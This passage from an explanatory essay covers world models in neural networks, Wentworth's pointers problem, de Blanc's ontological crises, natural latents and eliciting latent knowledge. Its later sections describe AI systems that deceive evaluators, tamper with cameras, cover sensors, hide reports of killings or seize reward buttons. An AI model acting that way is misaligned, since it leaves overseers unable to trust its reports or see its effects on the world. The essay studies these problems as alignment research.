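Vafa and colleagues suspect that their orbit network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that each work for some inputs, with no general rule or shared state behind them. A passenger with 300 direct rules about dangers has such a collection. Similarly, a program that compares two lengths could follow a general rule and convert both to metres, or it could combine the narrow rules "the length with the larger number is greater" and "a length in kilometres is greater than one in metres". The narrow rules would work well until the program had to compare 2 kilometres with 5,000 metres, where they disagree.

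Cases like that are one way to tell a world model from a bag of heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares candidate explanations by how well each predicts a model's answers and the effects of interventions. Interventions are the stronger test, because a larger bag of heuristics could always explain good answers alone. Changing a state in a world model should change everything that depends on it, as moving the taxi changes which turns are legal and which one leads to the destination, while changing one heuristic should affect only the cases it covers.

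A network can also fall between the two. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes networks that learn a kind of addition by first fitting individual sums and only later learning a single rule that covers them all. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a network can perform very well while its abilities remain split into redundant fragments that interfere with one another. Some parts of a network may therefore have a world model while others do not.

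### Activity that mirrors an observer's uncertainty

An agent that can't see the state of the world may do best to represent how likely each state is. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers do this. One of their examples is a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can update the probability of each point *j* after seeing a digit *x*:

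*new P*(*j*) = Σ *P*(*i*) *P*(*x*, *j* | *i*) / *P*(*x*), summed over the points *i*.

| Digits seen | Next digit is the fixed 0 | Next digit is the fixed 1 | Next digit is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The three observers differ in their beliefs and later predictions, but they all give the same probability that the next digit will be 1. One might therefore expect a transformer trained to predict only the next digit to treat the three cases alike.

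Transformers distinguish such cases. For a source with 36 possible belief states, many of which imply the same next digit, the distances between the network's activity patterns matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-digit predictions. For another source, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from 64 activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed.

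After a 1 and a 0, the source in the table is at one definite point in its cycle, while the ideal belief is divided equally between two points. Activity that mirrors this belief matches what the evidence supports, given how the source works, even though it doesn't match the source's current state. A researcher who probed only for the true state would wrongly conclude that the network had failed to represent the source.

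These worlds are very small. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that small transformers reproduce exact probabilities almost perfectly in controlled tasks. The evidence from large language models is still limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search that found only one group of features for which both prediction and intervention supported this interpretation.

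### When a state counts as a belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies something close to Dennett's test for belief. It tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict its choices in new decision problems. It does for highly capable models, and the probabilities these models give when prompted are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict their choices.

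Finding a belief inside the model is harder. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal state:

- **Accuracy**: it is largely right about the world.
- **Coherence**: its verdicts fit together, so the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.
- **Uniformity**: it works the same way across different subjects.
- **Use**: the model's behaviour depends on it.

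Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own to show that an internal state is a belief. A state that tracked what most people believe would be right about nearly every sentence a researcher tried. Many internal structures are coherent, and even a state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly so. Uniformity across subjects lets researchers test a probe on familiar subjects and then rely on it for unfamiliar ones. An organisational construct could be coherent and used by the network, but accuracy applies to it only if there is some fact for it to be right about.

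Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see how well it holds. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared three ways of implanting a false fact, which were stating it in the prompt, editing the model's internal link between a subject and an object, and training the model on invented textbooks, news articles and academic papers that took the fact for granted. According to the summary in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), further training can produce beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle. This is what one would expect if a model's beliefs form a web, since a claim that conflicts with basic knowledge also conflicts with many other beliefs.

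### Whether different networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their internal structures converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their designs and training data differ. If they do converge, the world they have in common might explain it. Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the evidence so far supports only a weaker claim.

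Much of that evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Researchers feed the same items to two networks, list each item's nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many the two lists share. Suppose one network places Paris, Lyon, Osaka and Tokyo at 0, 1, 10 and 11 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Every city has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the distance between Lyon and Osaka is 9 in the first and 2 in the second.

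In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the similarity scores for the level expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours after the correction, but the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction method could itself have removed that growth, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

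Even complete convergence would not show that the networks match the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored higher than trained ones on a common measure of similarity, 0.86 against 0.61, because they share a design. Trained networks may also be alike because they learned from the same text, including its mistakes. In a comparison of four models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three reliably grouped concepts that people tend to mention together, but only one grouped synonyms.

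### States that guide behaviour but match no place

Few experiments have looked for constructs, meaning internal states that a network uses but that correspond to nothing outside it. Researchers must choose what a probe will detect, and they usually choose something in the world, such as a latitude, a disc or a force. These methods are much better at finding states that correspond to the world than at finding constructs, so the small number of constructs found so far is weak evidence of how many there are.

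The taxi network contains two candidates. One is a single direction in its activations, which Beckmann and colleagues found and call "commit-to-goal". When they turn it up, the taxi takes something close to the shortest route, and when they turn it down, the taxi wanders. The direction is probably best understood as a goal or procedure, like the household program's instruction to reorder, because it affects how the taxi travels and does not represent a street, an intersection or where anything is.

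The other candidate is a "give-up" feature. It becomes active when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, and it makes the network more likely to end the ride. It connects a long journey and a distant goal to stopping, much as "emergency" connects a fire to calling for help. One could object, as with the "bargain" flag, that the feature corresponds to a complicated fact, that the taxi is unlikely to arrive within its limit of 99 moves. Researchers could test this by retraining the network with a different limit. If the feature then became active earlier or later in a ride to match, it would be tracking the chance of arriving. If it still became active after the same number of moves, it would look more like a habit that links one internal state to another.

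## What happens when a goal mentions a construct

An agent states its goals in the same internal terms as its beliefs. The passenger on the Underground has a goal about emergencies, and "emergency" may stand only for a list of cases. This causes no problem as long as the list is the whole definition. The passenger can then replace the goal with a separate goal for each case, and what happens on the train determines whether the passenger has met each one.

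A goal becomes ambiguous when it uses a term with two definitions that give different answers in some cases. Suppose a battery begins to leak in someone's suitcase on a train. Leaks aren't on the railway company's list, but this one is well worth calling for help about. A passenger who stays seated meets the goal if it is to respond to whatever is on the list, but fails if it is to respond whenever help would be worthwhile, and nothing in the goal determines which definition to keep.

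### A tree and a ghost

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most human goals carry this risk. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, all of which they infer from light and sound. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth therefore describes human values as a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they may never find out.

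This is awkward for a machine that is trying to help, because its predictions may be poor if it adopts the person's model, but the variables in the person's goal may not exist in its own, better model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in someone's model correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

Suppose Maria wants the old oak outside her house to survive the winter, and her machine's model contains cells, water and sunlight but no trees. The machine can probably still work out what she means. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a very different model could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree gives information about the others. There is then a definite fact about whether Maria's goal is met, and it doesn't depend on her opinion. In January, when the branches are bare, she may think the oak is dead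 while the machine can detect that it is alive.

Maria also wants her grandmother's ghost to be content. She believes the ghost is restless whenever the doors stick and the bread goes mouldy. Both happen in damp weather. The machine's model contains humidity but no ghosts, so its closest match for "the ghost is restless" is damp air, and the machine might buy a dehumidifier. The doors would open smoothly and Maria would be delighted, but she wanted her grandmother to be at peace, not dry air. If there is no ghost, nothing the machine does can achieve that goal.

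When a goal refers to something that doesn't exist, it may be unclear whether the goal should simply lapse. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, describes a person who explains their values of honesty, diligence and duty to family by what the ghosts of their ancestors would want. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep the values and drop the explanation. They might instead give up everything they had justified by ghosts and keep only things like pleasure and beauty. Or they could go through their values one by one, asking which they would have held anyway. Demski argues that the person may not trust their own first reaction, so even if a machine predicted that reaction perfectly, the prediction wouldn't establish what they ought to want.

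Demski doubts the machine should always look for the best translation, because there may be no good one. He suggests it should use models that, by the person's own standards, track what the person cares about. His example is depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another rather than a single hidden cause. A patient who thinks of it as one hidden thing can still trust a leading psychiatrist to judge it better than they can. This seems right for depression but works less well for ghosts, since Maria might think a medium is the best judge of her grandmother's mood.

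### An agent that changes its mind about the world

An agent can face the same difficulty with its own goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model.

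His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second table, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The agent can then value a new state by averaging the old values:

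*U*₁(new state) = Σ *U*₀(old state) × φ(old state | new state), summed over the old states.

He also needs a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action with the old model and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The observations should agree as well. With *D* for a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the agent chooses the maps that minimise

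Σ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over the actions.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best map his program found and the resulting values for the agent's goal and for a second goal, being in the left half of the corridor.

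| New location | Old location it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal survives, but the second doesn't, because nothing in the old goal determines whether the middle of a five-part corridor belongs to its left half. Suppose the agent can either stay in the middle or toss a coin that sends it to one end or the other. The coin toss is worth 0.5 and the map gives the middle a higher value, so the agent stays. But because the corridor is symmetrical, the mirror image of this map fits the two models equally well. That map gives the middle a value of 0.496, so the agent would toss the coin. De Blanc's program also found several different maps depending on where its search began, and he reported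 the best of ten runs.

The method does something odd with a construct that names nothing. Suppose an agent's old model has two states, "ghost content" and "ghost restless", which look identical. Lighting incense always leads to the first and doing nothing always leads to the second. The new model has no ghost and only one state. The map has to give that state some probability *p* of counting as "ghost content", and the only part of de Blanc's formula that depends on *p* is

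−2 log *p* − 2 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* is one half. The new state is therefore worth 0.5 whether or not the agent lights incense. The goal is still there, but it no longer recommends anything. Nor can the map register that the ghost doesn't exist, because the probabilities of the old states must add up to 1.

In practice, de Blanc expects an agent to divide its belief among many models. If the agent gives the ghost model a probability of 1%, lighting incense raises the expected value by 0.01. The other models, which share the remaining 99%, contribute the same amount whether or not it lights incense. An agent with no other goals would therefore keep lighting incense however unlikely it thought the ghost was. It would act as if the construct referred to something, because only in that case could its actions affect the outcome.

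### Concepts that are sure to translate

Some concepts carry over to any adequate model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the parts, so that once you know its value, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whichever variable the second agent uses, exactly when one can work out the value of the first agent's variable from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. They call such a variable a natural latent.

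The condition is necessary because the second agent could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its variable. Either one trivially accounts for the connection between the two. A variable that is sure to be a function of the second agent's variable must therefore be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed box very nearly meets the condition, because measuring it in any one region gives the temperature of the rest. The theorem allows for small errors. "Blegg", the hidden class in the factory example, also comes close if there are enough features. If each feature is right 90% of the time, twenty features can be split into two groups of ten, each of which identifies the class about 99.9% of the time. With only four features split into two pairs, each pair identifies the class only 90% of the time.

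The ghost may pass too. If the doors and the bread each reveal whether the ghost is "restless", and humidity explains both, then restlessness is a function of humidity. The theorem guarantees that the machine can translate Maria's variable, but it doesn't show that she would care about the result.

Wentworth and Lorell see natural latents as a first step. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth calls them a major foothold and writes that the next one has yet to be found. The theory describes what information a concept should carry, but gives much less detail about how a mind would represent it or what laws would connect one concept to another. One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so may not be natural for an AI. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the theory for having few worked examples, which are only loosely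 tied to the mathematics.

### Asking a network about a diamond

Translation matters even when everyone agrees that the thing in question exists. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast people like best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a false picture on the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it couldn't forecast the picture. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to reveal what the predictor represents.

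People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal states into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point in the vault contains the diamond. The "human simulator" takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

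| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could detect | no | yes |

Only the third row separates them, and people can't label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the simpler reporter, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But translation can get more complicated as the predictor grows, while human reasoning stays the same, so the simulator may end up simpler. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could defeat this proposal by using that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would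 consider possible.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either on a solution or on understanding why the problem is hard. The clearest recent progress has been in understanding the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent will learn to imitate the evaluator and give dishonest answers. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an imitator. This second result assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well, so it does not rule out methods that examine a network's internal states or favour honest agents in some other way.

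Experiments have followed both routes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from networks whose outputs were wrong. It also trains an alternate persona within the model to reveal what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training, in the hope that the model will learn how to answer an ideal evaluator. An Anthropic post from August 2026 still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

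So far, this covers only the easier half of the problem. Christiano and colleagues considered only questions with plain answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables, and ask what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable that the agent's model lacks. "Is my grandmother's ghost content?" is such a question. An honest machine could answer that there is no ghost, but if the question is "Is this an emergency?", a flat denial would mislead the passenger, who needs to know about the fire.

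### Goals about observations

Someone who thinks that only observations and actions must match the world can answer all these cases by stating goals in terms of observations. An agent that replaces its whole model still gets the same kinds of signal from its sensors. De Blanc mentions AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which always tries to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. Such an agent never has an ontological crisis. Even Maria's second goal becomes achievable if she restates it as doors that don't stick and bread that stays fresh.

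The standard objection is that an agent can meet a goal of this kind by altering the observations. A robot whose goal is to keep a smoke detector silent will cover the detector if that takes one unit of effort and putting out a fire takes five. De Blanc rejects observational goals for this reason, since an agent's builders care about its effects on the world and signals only stand in for those effects. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible futures and learns which they prefer. People rank a future low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer futures in which the killings go unreported.

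Adding sensors makes cheating harder. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they don't want to rely on it, because people would have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Another remedy is to have the agent judge each plan by its present goal instead of by the reward it would later receive. Demski explains that this removes the incentive to seize control of a reward button. But it doesn't stop the robot from covering its detector, because doing so satisfies the robot's present goal.

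A better observational goal would mention what people *would* see if they looked. "Anyone who opened the vault would find the diamond" rules out a false picture on the camera. It doesn't rule out a convincing fake unless the goal specifies an inspector who can tell diamonds from fakes, and then the goal refers to diamonds again. The agent would also have to predict the results of inspections that nobody carries out, which requires a model of what is in the vault.
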